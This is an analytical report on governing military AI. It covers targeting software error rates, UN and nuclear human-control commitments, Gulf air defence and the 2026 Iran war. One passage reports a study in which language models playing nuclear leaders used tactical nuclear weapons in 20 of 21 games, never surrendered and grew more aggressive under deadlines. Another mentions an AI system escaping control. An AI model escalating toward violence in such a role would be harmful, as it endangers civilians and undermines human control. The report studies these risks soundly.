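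Even a thorough test can mislead if targets are much rarer in war than they were in the test. Suppose a supplier tests software for detecting launchers by placing 100 launchers among 900 other vehicles on a desert range. The software finds 90 of the launchers and wrongly flags 9 of the other vehicles, so 91% of its alerts are correct. In the war, 20 launchers are hidden in a district with 10,000 trucks and buses. With the same error rates, the software finds 18 launchers and wrongly flags 100 other vehicles, so only 15% of its alerts are correct. A commander who quotes the 91% figure from a genuine test report may sincerely believe that nearly every proposed target is a launcher.

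The officer on duty that night receives 118 proposed targets. Comparing one with the original video takes ten minutes, so checking them all would take almost 20 hours. The commander wants the strikes within two hours, which leaves about a minute for each target. The Pathways say that decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement" and that the degree of human involvement should take account of training and fatigue, but they set no minimum time for review. The log will show 118 human approvals, so the strikes will have met the requirement on paper.

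The commander could comply in practice by limiting the software to 12 proposals, as many as one officer can check in two hours. But some of the launchers would then survive and might fire. More officers could check more proposals, if the army had them. The risk from surviving launchers is the main reason to expect that even a commander who takes the rules seriously would comply only on paper in wartime.

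The off switch has a similar problem. If the analysts who used to look for launchers have been reassigned, switching off the software leaves the army with no target list. A commander will be very reluctant to do that during a missile attack, even after the software has started to mistake school buses for launchers.

Armies already use such systems in combat. Klare (2026) notes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that American forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026.

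### What the General Assembly has asked for

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain, on 24 December 2024. According to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the resolution affirms that international law applies throughout an AI system's life cycle and encourages states to address the opportunities and risks. It also asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. The General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) lists 22 sponsors of the draft, including the United States but no Gulf state.

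Only 31 states replied in time for the UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), whereas 73 had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier. The 31 included no GCC members and only one Arab state, Egypt. Some governments wanted a legally binding framework, while others saw no need for new law yet. Several rejected even the idea of norms for "responsible" use because states had not agreed on it. Argentina wanted to avoid premature regulation and to distinguish lethal from non-lethal uses.

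Guterres recommended a dedicated UN process and encouraged regional organisations to develop their own measures for transparency and trust. Southeast Asian defence ministers adopted a joint statement on military AI in 2025, and their counterparts in the Americas adopted a declaration in 2024. The GCC has no known equivalent.

The second resolution, 80/58, convened three days of informal talks in Geneva. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Saudi Arabia abstained, along with Argentina, Belarus, Iran and Nicaragua. No other GCC state opposed the text or abstained. The United States went from sponsoring the first resolution to opposing the second within a year, after a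 change of administration. It argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty.

The talks, which Klare describes as the first such gathering under UN auspices, took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 without the United States. Many participants warned that faster decisions in combat increase the risk of unintended escalation. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia rejected any binding measure. Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026), a critical account of the thirteen sessions, reports that they left more questions open than they settled, but participants generally agreed that the discussion should continue.

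Most states wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured a working group open to every member, according to Just Security. China supported a new process. Russia preferred the UN Disarmament Commission, where any state can block a decision, and called the REAIM summits "destructive". UNODA was to send a factual summary to the First Committee for its autumn session, which came before the CCW conference in November. Many governments wanted to know what would happen to the autonomous weapons talks before starting another set. States are not known to have created a working group since.

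Just Security suggests that promising to decide by consensus might bring Russia and the United States into a new group. It probably would, but it would also let them severely weaken any text. Under the same rule, those two countries reduced the CCW mandate to an undefined "instrument" in November. A group that decided by vote could at least finish a text, and states that disliked it could decline to follow it.

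### Do voluntary rules lead to law or delay it?

Supporters of voluntary rules note that armies are adopting AI whatever diplomats decide. Horowitz and Kahn argue that armed forces want to learn how to use it safely and effectively, and that talks about restrictions may not keep up with the systems already in use. Exercises and shared advice can improve practice now. Once an army routinely tests and reviews its software, a legal duty to do so adds little work. Some states told Guterres that voluntary norms could become the basis for law.

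Nuclear safety offers a precedent for part of this argument. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on warning other countries about a release of radioactive material. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days. By September, states had turned the guidelines into a treaty. Negotiators could work from an existing text once the disaster had created the political will, but the Soviet government had not developed a habit of warning its neighbours under the guidelines.

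Critics worry that voluntary rules let governments look active while they put off prohibitions. Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) pointed out that human rights law already binds states in peace and war, and called for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Voluntary texts can also make existing duties look optional. For example, the many states that joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of new weapons, but the Declaration lists this review as one of several recommended steps.

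The evidence that voluntary rules delay a treaty is weak. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama all endorsed the Pathways, and nine months later they were among the seven states asking for a binding CCW protocol within a year. Russia and the United States, which did most to weaken the CCW mandate, have not endorsed the Pathways, so they can hardly offer it as a substitute for a treaty. The critics have a better example in the United States' own record, since it argued for a voluntary text on autonomous weapons in November 2026, after it had stopped work on its own voluntary declaration. It seems unlikely that the current administration sees such texts as a step towards law.

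The argument about habits also has a problem, because an army can get into the habit of approving 118 targets in two hours and describing this as human judgement. After a campaign, an endorsing government could show which habit its forces have by publishing how long officers spent on each proposed target and how many they rejected. Well-designed audit trails would contain both figures, and publishing them would reveal very little about how the software works.

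## Keeping nuclear launch decisions with people

A leader who orders a nuclear strike by mistake may not get a second chance, unlike an officer who approves a bad target and can be more careful the next day. Several nuclear-armed states have therefore promised that people will keep control of the decision to launch. Most of these promises cover only that final decision, but AI can influence every step leading up to it.

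### Where AI could enter

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to order and carry out a nuclear launch, or to hold its weapons back. The process starts with early warning. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, radars track objects in flight, and software can help distinguish a missile from a forest fire or a space launch. Analysts then combine the warning with other intelligence, such as whether the enemy's submarines have left port, to judge whether an attack is under way and who is behind it. Planners match weapons to targets and prepare options for the leader. Communications networks carry warnings up to the leader and orders down to the forces, and AI could summarise these messages or route them around damaged links.

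The best-known promises cover only the last stage, launch. The Soviet Union came close to automating this stage in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system designed to send launch orders if a nuclear attack had killed the leadership. A small crew in a bunker reportedly still had to approve a launch.

The United States already uses AI at the earlier stages. In a July speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball quoted the commander of American nuclear forces as saying that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data. Kimball warned that faster processing could weaken human oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it. In *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (ABC News, 2026), Robin Geiss, the head of UNIDIR,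 said AI is spreading into so many tasks, including early warning and reconnaissance, that it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control".

### A false alarm with a human in charge

Suppose a nuclear-armed state has promised that only its president can order a launch. During a crisis, one of its satellites detects five flashes near an enemy missile base. They come from a fire at a fuel depot, but the satellite's software classifies them as missile launches.

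The software directs a radar station to part of the sky. The radar has its own AI, which becomes more sensitive wherever the satellite has flagged something, and it misclassifies noise as five objects. Another program combines the two reports and reports to the president that two systems have confirmed an attack, with 91% confidence. The planning software lists three ways to strike back but not the option of waiting, because its designers built it to plan strikes. The president has six minutes, considers the evidence calmly and orders a launch.

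The figure of 91% would be right if the two systems were independent. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 suspicious events, 100 are real attacks. Each system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless events, so the satellite would flag 99 attacks and 999 harmless events. An independent radar would confirm about 98 of those attacks and 10 of the false alarms, so 98 of the 108 events flagged by both systems would be real attacks. But a satellite alert makes this radar more likely to report an attack, even when the event is harmless. If the radar confirms every alert, only 99 of the 1,098 confirmed alerts, or 9%, are real attacks.

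The state has kept its promise, since a person made the decision and could have refused. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov judged a Soviet alarm to be false partly because ground radars had not confirmed it. The president in this example had no such clue, because the software had turned one mistake into two reports that agreed.

The state could reduce this danger by keeping at least one warning channel free of AI and by showing the president which reports depend on each other. It could also decide never to launch on warning alone, although a government that doubts its weapons would survive a first strike will find that hard to accept. A promise to keep the launch decision with people does not require the state to take any of these measures.

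### From the 2022 statements to the UN resolution

The United States, Britain and France made the first joint promise in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It was also one of the broadest, committing them to human involvement in, and control over, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The United States put similar wording in its Nuclear Posture Review that October. Britain had already promised in June to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, regardless of how it used AI in its strategic systems.

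The satellite and the radar in the example both informed the president's decision. Because the 2022 wording includes "informing", it would cover them if they counted as critical. But each government decides what is critical, and "involvement" could mean as little as an officer watching a screen.

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement does not cover whatever informs that decision. It was still an achievement, because China had not previously joined the United States in such a commitment.

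Mexico then proposed a resolution that went much further, and the UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025. In the resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), states demand human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. They urge nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain how they will put this into practice. The preamble mentions several of the failures in the example, including automation bias, misleading outputs and less time to respond. It also notes that AI could help verify disarmament.

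Every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. The UN General Assembly's record shows a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The earlier committee vote was 115 to 8. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the opponents in that vote as Argentina, Burundi and six of the nine nuclear-armed states: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it in committee.

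Britain, France and the United States rejected a principle they had announced themselves. The American delegation objected to a companion resolution on military AI in general because it risked "creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The objection fits the Trump administration's hostility to UN rules on AI, but it doesn't explain the French and British votes.

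The wording of the nuclear resolution suggests some plausible reasons. A demand for human oversight of whole communications systems could, taken literally, cover the routing of military messages, which machines have done for decades. A government might also fear that explaining its safeguards would help an enemy get around them. The Assembly tried to address this worry by asking states to share information voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

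*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, calls the resolution a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The resolution did give states a reason to keep discussing the subject, and they put it on the Assembly's agenda for the following session.

### What states have said since

The issue came up next at the spring 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nearly every state belongs to the treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons for now but requires them to pursue disarmament. The other members agree not to acquire any. Early drafts of the conference's final document mentioned AI in nuclear command and control. According to InDepthNews, only Russia opposed this language, and the final draft left it out.

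If that account is right, Britain, France and the United States were willing to accept some wording on AI six months after voting against the General Assembly's version. This suggests they objected more to the resolution's breadth or origin than to the principle of human control.

The draft failed anyway when the conference closed on 22 May without an agreed outcome, apparently because the United States insisted on references to Iran's nuclear programme (Arms Control Association, *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, 2026). It was the third review conference in a row to fail (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, had expired in February.

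Washington and Beijing have made more progress with each other. In September, American and Chinese security experts warned of a danger that a promise about launch decisions would not address. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the victim might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked it, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The other government might not know about the interference. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed later that month to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. A proposed alert system between the two countries could prevent a war in the experts' scenario if one side quickly reported that an AI system had escaped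 control and the other side believed it.

Donald Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 statement because it includes conventional operations. It is also weaker in some ways, because Bessent didn't mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike would surely count as a major operation, and a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit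 in Miami, where they could put the promise in writing.

The 75 parties to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons made the most recent call for nuclear-armed states to ensure human control on 4 December. Unlike the General Assembly, they explicitly named early-warning systems among the areas of risk. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

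| Date | Who agreed | What people should control | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Britain, France, United States | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Joint policy paper |
| November 2024 | China, United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders' statement |
| December 2025 | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | UN resolution |
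| November 2026 | China, United States | "Major" military operations | Understanding described by an American minister |
| December 2026 | 75 parties to the ban treaty | Nuclear weapons, with a warning about AI in command and early warning | Conference declaration |

Apart from the 2022 paper, the broader promises about nuclear systems come from states without nuclear weapons. Even so, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may have more potential than agreements in other areas of AI or nuclear policy. The American and Chinese statements support this view. The main evidence against it is the conduct at the NPT conference of Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals.

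### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models make such decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally made an action more severe than the model had chosen, to represent accidents.

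At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent, even when losing badly. Threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

These results don't mean that a real crisis involving AI would have a 95% chance of going nuclear. Payne chose the scenarios and the available actions, and different choices might have produced far fewer strikes. The models may also have treated the exercise as a game in which nobody dies. No human players faced the same crises under the same rules, so the study can't establish that the models were more reckless than people would have been. Developers have also replaced all three models with newer ones.

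The finding about deadlines is more useful, because a defence ministry that tested a model only in exercises without a deadline could conclude that the model was cautious and then get very different advice with six minutes left. The finding comes from a small number of games, but a ministry could easily check it for any model it planned to use.

Advice is also a more realistic use of language models than command, since no government has proposed letting one lead it through a nuclear crisis. Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to choose between responses in 400 expert-written scenarios for their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. The models differed considerably in how readily they recommended escalation. They also often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Rival leaders who consulted the same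 model could therefore get advice that pushed one of them harder towards confrontation.

Promises of human control depend on whether people would follow the AI's advice, which neither study measured. Researchers could present experienced officers with the false alarm described above, giving half of them AI assessments and the other half only the original sensor data. If many more officers in the AI group recommended a launch, a rule that a human must decide would be too weak.

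### The Gulf states and a region without nuclear weapons

Eight states opposed the nuclear resolution in committee. None was a GCC member, so each of the six GCC states supported it, abstained or missed the vote. Supporting it would fit the GCC's decades-old call for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In 2005 the GCC's Secretary General suggested starting with the Gulf itself. Egypt sponsors a yearly General Assembly resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the region, an idea Arab states have backed since the 1970s. The resolution passed by 173 votes to 3 in 2025, with 3 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. Kuwait chaired a 2021 session of the UN conference on a Middle East zone free of all weapons of mass destruction. Israel has stayed away from that conference.

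The two aims are compatible, because the 2025 resolution calls for human control only until states have eliminated nuclear weapons and says that reducing risk is no substitute for disarmament. A zone would also protect the region more thoroughly, because if neither Israel nor Iran had nuclear weapons, neither would have a nuclear command system to automate.

However, a zone limited to the Middle East would not cover the arsenals of India and Pakistan. If a false alarm led either country to launch, fallout, refugees and lost trade could affect the Gulf within days. Saudi Arabia has a particular interest in Pakistan's safeguards because the two countries signed a mutual defence agreement in September 2025. It could ask Pakistan to publish the kind of policy the resolution calls for.

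Israel would be much harder to persuade, because it has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons and could hardly publish rules for controlling them without confirming it. The GCC could still add human control of nuclear systems to its regular statements on weapons of mass destruction. The General Assembly has invited regional forums to develop "common understandings" on the subject, and the six GCC governments could agree on one without waiting for Israel or for the zone.

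## Military AI in the Gulf and the 2026 war

No known GCC text limits how members' armed forces may use AI. None of the 162 paragraphs in the GCC General Secretariat's communiqué from the December 2025 summit is about military AI. The defence ministers' statement of September 2025 and the leaders' statement of April 2026 both cover missile defence but do not mention AI. Press reports of the defence ministers' meeting in November 2026 do not mention it either.

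The GCC's *Gulf Cooperation Council Vision for Regional Security* (2024) was the organisation's first public statement of its kind. In *A New Vision*, Aluwaisheg (2025), a GCC assistant secretary-general, lists its 15 joint efforts, which include cybersecurity and a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, but not AI. He adds that the vision draws on a larger security framework and a matrix of current and emerging threats, neither of which the GCC has published. A rule on military AI could be in an older communiqué or in those unpublished documents, though a secret rule would not reassure neighbouring states.

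### The defence pact and the missing warning system

The GCC's military cooperation is based on the Joint Defence Agreement, which the members signed at their Bahrain summit in December 2000. Brown and Katzman (2001), in *Gulf Cooperation Council Defense Agreement*, a report for the US Congress, noted that the GCC had not published the text. They thought it unlikely that an attack on one member would automatically oblige the others to mobilise. Alhurra's *GCC Defense Pact Faces a Real Test* reports that experts still ask whether the pact is a true military alliance.

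GCC members have rarely fought together. According to the Middle East Institute, they had called up their joint force three times by mid-June 2026, in 1991, 2003 and 2011. When Iran attacked in 2026, each state defended itself, and the GCC as an organisation took no further military action.

In September 2025, Israel bombed a Hamas-affiliated site in Doha. Nine days later the Gulf defence ministers agreed on five measures, according to a statement from the GCC (2025):

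- share more intelligence through the GCC's Unified Military Command
- send a picture of the air situation to every member's operations centres
- speed up work on an early-warning system against ballistic missiles
- update the joint defence plans
- hold exercises for air operations centres and air defences within three months, then a live air exercise

Francesco Schiavi, a specialist in Gulf security, points out that the ministers didn't settle the hardest operational questions: common rules of engagement, how to protect their aircraft from each other's defences, and who would command and pay for expensive systems sent to a member under attack. A limit on automatic fire would naturally belong in the rules of engagement.

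Progress since then has been uneven. Al Majalla's *The GCC moves from ‘safe neutrality’ to ‘indivisible security’* reports that the members held joint exercises, including a naval one called Union 25, and discussed a "Gulf missile shield" of linked radars and air defences. *Gulf leaders seek progress on joint missile radar at Jeddah summit* (Mostafa, 2026) reports that the warning system was still unfinished in April 2026, when the leaders asked for faster work on it. The GCC had already agreed at its 2000 summit to move ahead with a $70 million early-warning system.

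On 10 November 2026, the defence ministers agreed to set up a forward military command in Kuwait with its own forces. According to Gulf Times' *GCC converges for forward military command in Kuwait* (2026), the GCC has not disclosed the size or exact role of these forces. Analysts cited in Malvisi's *Will the GCC's new military command in Kuwait strengthen Gulf defenses* (2026) think the command will need shared intelligence, firm troop commitments and the authority to respond without long political consultations.

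Like automation, that authority requires the governments to decide in advance what may be shot at, because a commander who had to consult six governments before firing at a missile would be too late. When they decide what the commander may shoot at, they could also decide what software may shoot at without the commander's approval.

A shared missile shield would also force the six Gulf governments to agree on which sites to defend first. Suppose 12 missiles are heading for different sites in Kuwait and Bahrain. The shield has 16 interceptors in range and fires two at each missile, so it can engage only eight. Software would have to rank the sites within seconds, and it might leave a Bahraini port undefended to protect a Kuwaiti desalination plant. Officers can't debate that choice during an attack, so the governments would have to agree beforehand on how the software ranks sites. None of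 the Gulf's AI ethics texts would help them much with this.

### What the Gulf states buy and build

Most of the automation in Gulf arsenals is in air defence. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE operate American Patriot and THAAD batteries, according to Schiavi. Qatar also has the Norwegian-built NASAMS 3, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE are buying South Korea's Cheongung II. Russian Pantsir systems provide close defence against drones. Several of these systems can track and engage targets with little human input, and Patriot has a fully automatic mode. The systems come from different suppliers and use different protocols, so they are hard to link.

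The UAE has gone furthest in building its own autonomous systems. In 2022 its state-owned arms company, EDGE Group, unveiled the Hunter 2-S, a swarm of small attack drones that exchange information in flight. In 2023 EDGE bought a majority stake in Milrem Robotics, an Estonian maker of uncrewed ground vehicles, and in 2025 it announced a joint venture with the American company Anduril to produce autonomous aircraft. Saudi Arabia has ordered Turkish Akıncı drones and plans to make some of them at home. Manufacturers use the word "autonomous" loosely, and it may mean only that an aircraft can fly its own route, not that it chooses whom to attack.

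Some Gulf researchers want the six states to develop such technology together. In *A new charter for artificial intelligence in the United Arab Emirates*, Ashraf Keshk of the Bahraini think tank Derasat recommends a joint military technology project under the GCC General Secretariat and shared training at the members' defence colleges. He also calls for a collective Gulf charter on AI, modelled on the UAE's national charter of July 2024, which includes human oversight among its 12 principles. Keshk expects those principles to support the UAE's use of AI in its armed forces, and he proposes no limits on that use. A joint project would be a good opportunity to set limits, because the six governments could write one specification that requires the same controls in every system.

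### Iran's attacks on the Gulf states

Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other Iranian cities on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by firing waves of missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases and assets in the region, according to Xinhua's *GCC defense ministers approve establishment of forward command in Kuwait* (2026). It also tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz.

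Nobody seriously disputes that Iran struck the Gulf states. The Italian Foreign Ministry's *Joint statement by GCC-EU Ministers’ meeting on recent developments* (2026) records that European and Gulf foreign ministers met on 5 March to discuss the attacks. Twelve Arab and Muslim governments met in Riyadh on 18 March to discuss them too. The Qatari Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement Issued by the Consultative Ministerial Meeting of the Foreign Ministers* (2026) lists every GCC state except Oman, which had often mediated between Iran and the United States. In April the GCC's leaders said that the attacks had killed people and damaged civilian facilities and infrastructure (GCC, 2026). Mostafa reported damage to water and energy sites after weeks of strikes. Malvisi describes Kuwait as the member that Iran hit hardest.

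Much less is known about how either side used AI. The GCC's leaders did not accuse Iran of using AI to choose targets. Iran's best-known attack drone, the Shahed-136, normally flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, so a person picks the target. The leaders praised their own forces for stopping missiles and drones, but did not mention how often a battery fired automatically or whether one ever fired at the wrong object.

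### Maven and the school in Minab

American forces identified targets in Iran with the help of Maven, software from the American company Palantir that combines images and other intelligence. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

That is one target every 86 seconds. The rate alone doesn't show that the officers' approval was a formality, because planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war and several teams can work at once. If there were 50 teams, each would have had 72 minutes per target.

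One strike on the first day of the war hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek reports that about 120 children were killed. Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, gives a total of 168 civilians in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). The figures may be compatible, since the second could include adults.

The explanations come mostly from unnamed officials. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reported that people involved in the Pentagon's investigation said American officials had known within hours that their own military was responsible. Press TV, an Iranian state outlet, has an obvious interest in that account, but the account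 fits what American officials have told other outlets.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

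Outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI could both have contributed. For example, a database might still list a building as a barracks years after a school moved in. If the software proposes the building as a target, an officer might look it up in the same database, find that the entries match and approve the strike. The software has then worked as designed and a human has made the decision, but nobody has checked the entry against a recent image that shows a playground. It is not known whether something like this happened in Minab. The investigators could find out from the age of the images, the record of what Maven proposed and the warnings that officers received.

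By 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released its findings on the school strike. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, but delayed a separate intelligence review, according to a CNN report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. American lawmakers demanded the results in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg reported that the investigation had been nearly finished for months, and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest (summarised in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026).

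### Would any accord have forbidden these attacks?

The law of war already covered both the American and the Iranian attacks. The accords on AI added very little.

| Rules | American targeting with Maven | Iran's attacks on the Gulf states |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Binding: attackers must do what is feasible to check that a target is military | Binding: no attacks aimed at civilian sites |
| Political Declaration on military AI | Endorsed by the United States: calls for testing, training and senior oversight, but bans no particular use | No known Iranian endorsement |
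| CCW | The United States is a party, but there is no protocol on autonomous weapons | Iran is not a party |
| Gulf and Arab ethics texts | Do not apply to the United States | Do not apply to Iran |

Israel is also bound by the law of war and is a party to the CCW. Neither Israel, Iran nor the United States has ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that spells out the duty to check targets, but the core of that duty binds all three as customary law. A mistaken strike on a school is a violation if the attackers neglected precautions they could have taken, but the mistake alone does not make it one. If officers did ignore warnings about Minab, they may well have broken this rule whether or not AI was involved.

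The Political Declaration asks armed forces to train people about automation bias, so over-reliance on Maven would be the kind of failure that the United States promised to prevent, though not a breach of law. A CCW protocol on autonomous weapons probably would not have applied, because officers formally approve the targets that Maven proposes. The understanding that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in November, that a human should be involved in launching any major operation, would also have allowed the whole campaign.

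The rules that decide whether Iran's attacks were lawful are not specific to AI. A missile attack on a desalination plant is just as unlawful when a person deliberately aims the missile as when software does. The GCC's leaders based their protest on international law and the UN Charter, and invoked the right of self-defence under Article 51.

### What the war changes for the Gulf

The attacks give the Gulf states more reason to protect automatic air defence in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. A ballistic missile fired from 240 kilometres away arrives in roughly five minutes, so Gulf governments are unlikely to accept a rule that requires an officer to approve each interception.

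The Gulf states also have more to gain from restraint by Iran and the armed groups it supports. The Gulf has many airports, refineries and water plants that depend on crews, often in places that are hard to defend. Small drones that recognise and attack people could kill or drive out the crew of such a site without damaging it much.

Gulf states that host American bases also have an interest in American restraint, because Iran treated those bases as targets. If software leads American officers to strike a school or a nuclear site by accident, Iran may retaliate against Kuwait or Bahrain before anyone has established what happened. A host government could reasonably ask how American forces on its territory check the targets that Maven proposes. It would have some leverage, because the United States needs the bases.

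The war also gives the Gulf states reasons to resist limits. Iran attacked civilian sites despite existing law, and a defence minister might conclude that another rule would restrain only the governments that obey it. The UAE would also give up possible export sales. Al-Jaber (2026), in *The Gulf’s unfinished defence infrastructure*, argues that a joint Gulf defence system is about strategic autonomy. A government that wants to depend less on Washington will want its own strike weapons. These objections are strong against a broad ban on autonomy in weapons, but weaker against a rule that exempts missile defence and prohibits something the Gulf states hardly need.

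### A regional clause and how it would work

Such a rule could be short: "No party will attack people unless a human has identified the target and approved the attack. Parties may use automatic systems against missiles and other uncrewed objects in flight."

An automatic battery could fire at a ballistic missile under this clause, because nothing with a crew moves like one. Slow drones are harder to identify, because they can look like light aircraft or helicopters on radar. A battery that fired automatically at every slow object would eventually kill a pilot, so a careful government would have officers check slow objects first.

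Officers have more time to check targets if they are warned earlier. Suppose 60 drones leave a site 240 kilometres away at 180 kilometres an hour and arrive together. Four officers are on duty, and each needs four minutes to check one drone. The local radar can't detect low-flying objects beyond about 60 kilometres, so the officers have 20 minutes. They can check 20 drones in that time, and they will be tempted to switch the battery to automatic for the other 40. If a neighbour's radar or aircraft had tracked the drones from launch, the officers would have 80 minutes, enough to check all 60. The shared air picture that the defence ministers ordered in 2025 would therefore make human control more practical as well as improve the defence. However, the ministers would need to extend the early-warning project to cover drones, because their statement mentioned only ballistic missiles.

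The clause would ban a drone that patrols an area and attacks anyone carrying a rifle. It would also ban a drone that searches for missile launchers and destroys them without human approval, because launchers have crews. Iran would welcome the second ban because its deterrent depends on its launchers surviving, and Israel and the United States would object for the same reason. The negotiators could narrow the clause to weapons that recognise people as targets, which would be easier for Israel to accept but less attractive to Iran.

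The clause would not have prevented the strike on Minab if, as Amodei said, a human makes the final decision. To address that kind of failure, it would need another sentence, such as "The person who approves an attack on a building must have seen evidence of its current use from the past seven days." Seven days is arbitrary, and clouds or jamming could prevent anyone from getting a recent image. But a fixed limit would rule out relying on a years-old database entry, while a general duty to exercise judgement might not.

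The six GCC states could adopt the clause by themselves at their next summit, which Saudi Arabia is due to host. The clause would give their joint command a common rule on automatic fire, and they could write it into their purchasing contracts. It would hardly reduce the danger of war, because they are unlikely to send such drones against each other. To reduce that danger, Iran, Israel and the United States would also have to join, and ideally Iraq too.

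A CCW protocol would be an awkward way to bring them together, because neither Iran nor Oman belongs to the convention. Israel and Iran are also very unlikely to sign a document together. Each government could instead send the UN Secretary-General an identical declaration that would take effect once the others had done the same. Oman and Qatar have experience carrying messages between Washington and Tehran, and the UAE and Bahrain have diplomatic relations with Israel. The GCC's leaders said in April that Iran had to make serious efforts to rebuild trust. Accepting the clause would be an easy first step for Iran, perhaps too easy to convince them, since its attacks in 2026 mostly relied on weapons that the clause would still allow. Gulf governments would also want to check compliance, which is hard because the same drone can operate with or without human approval.

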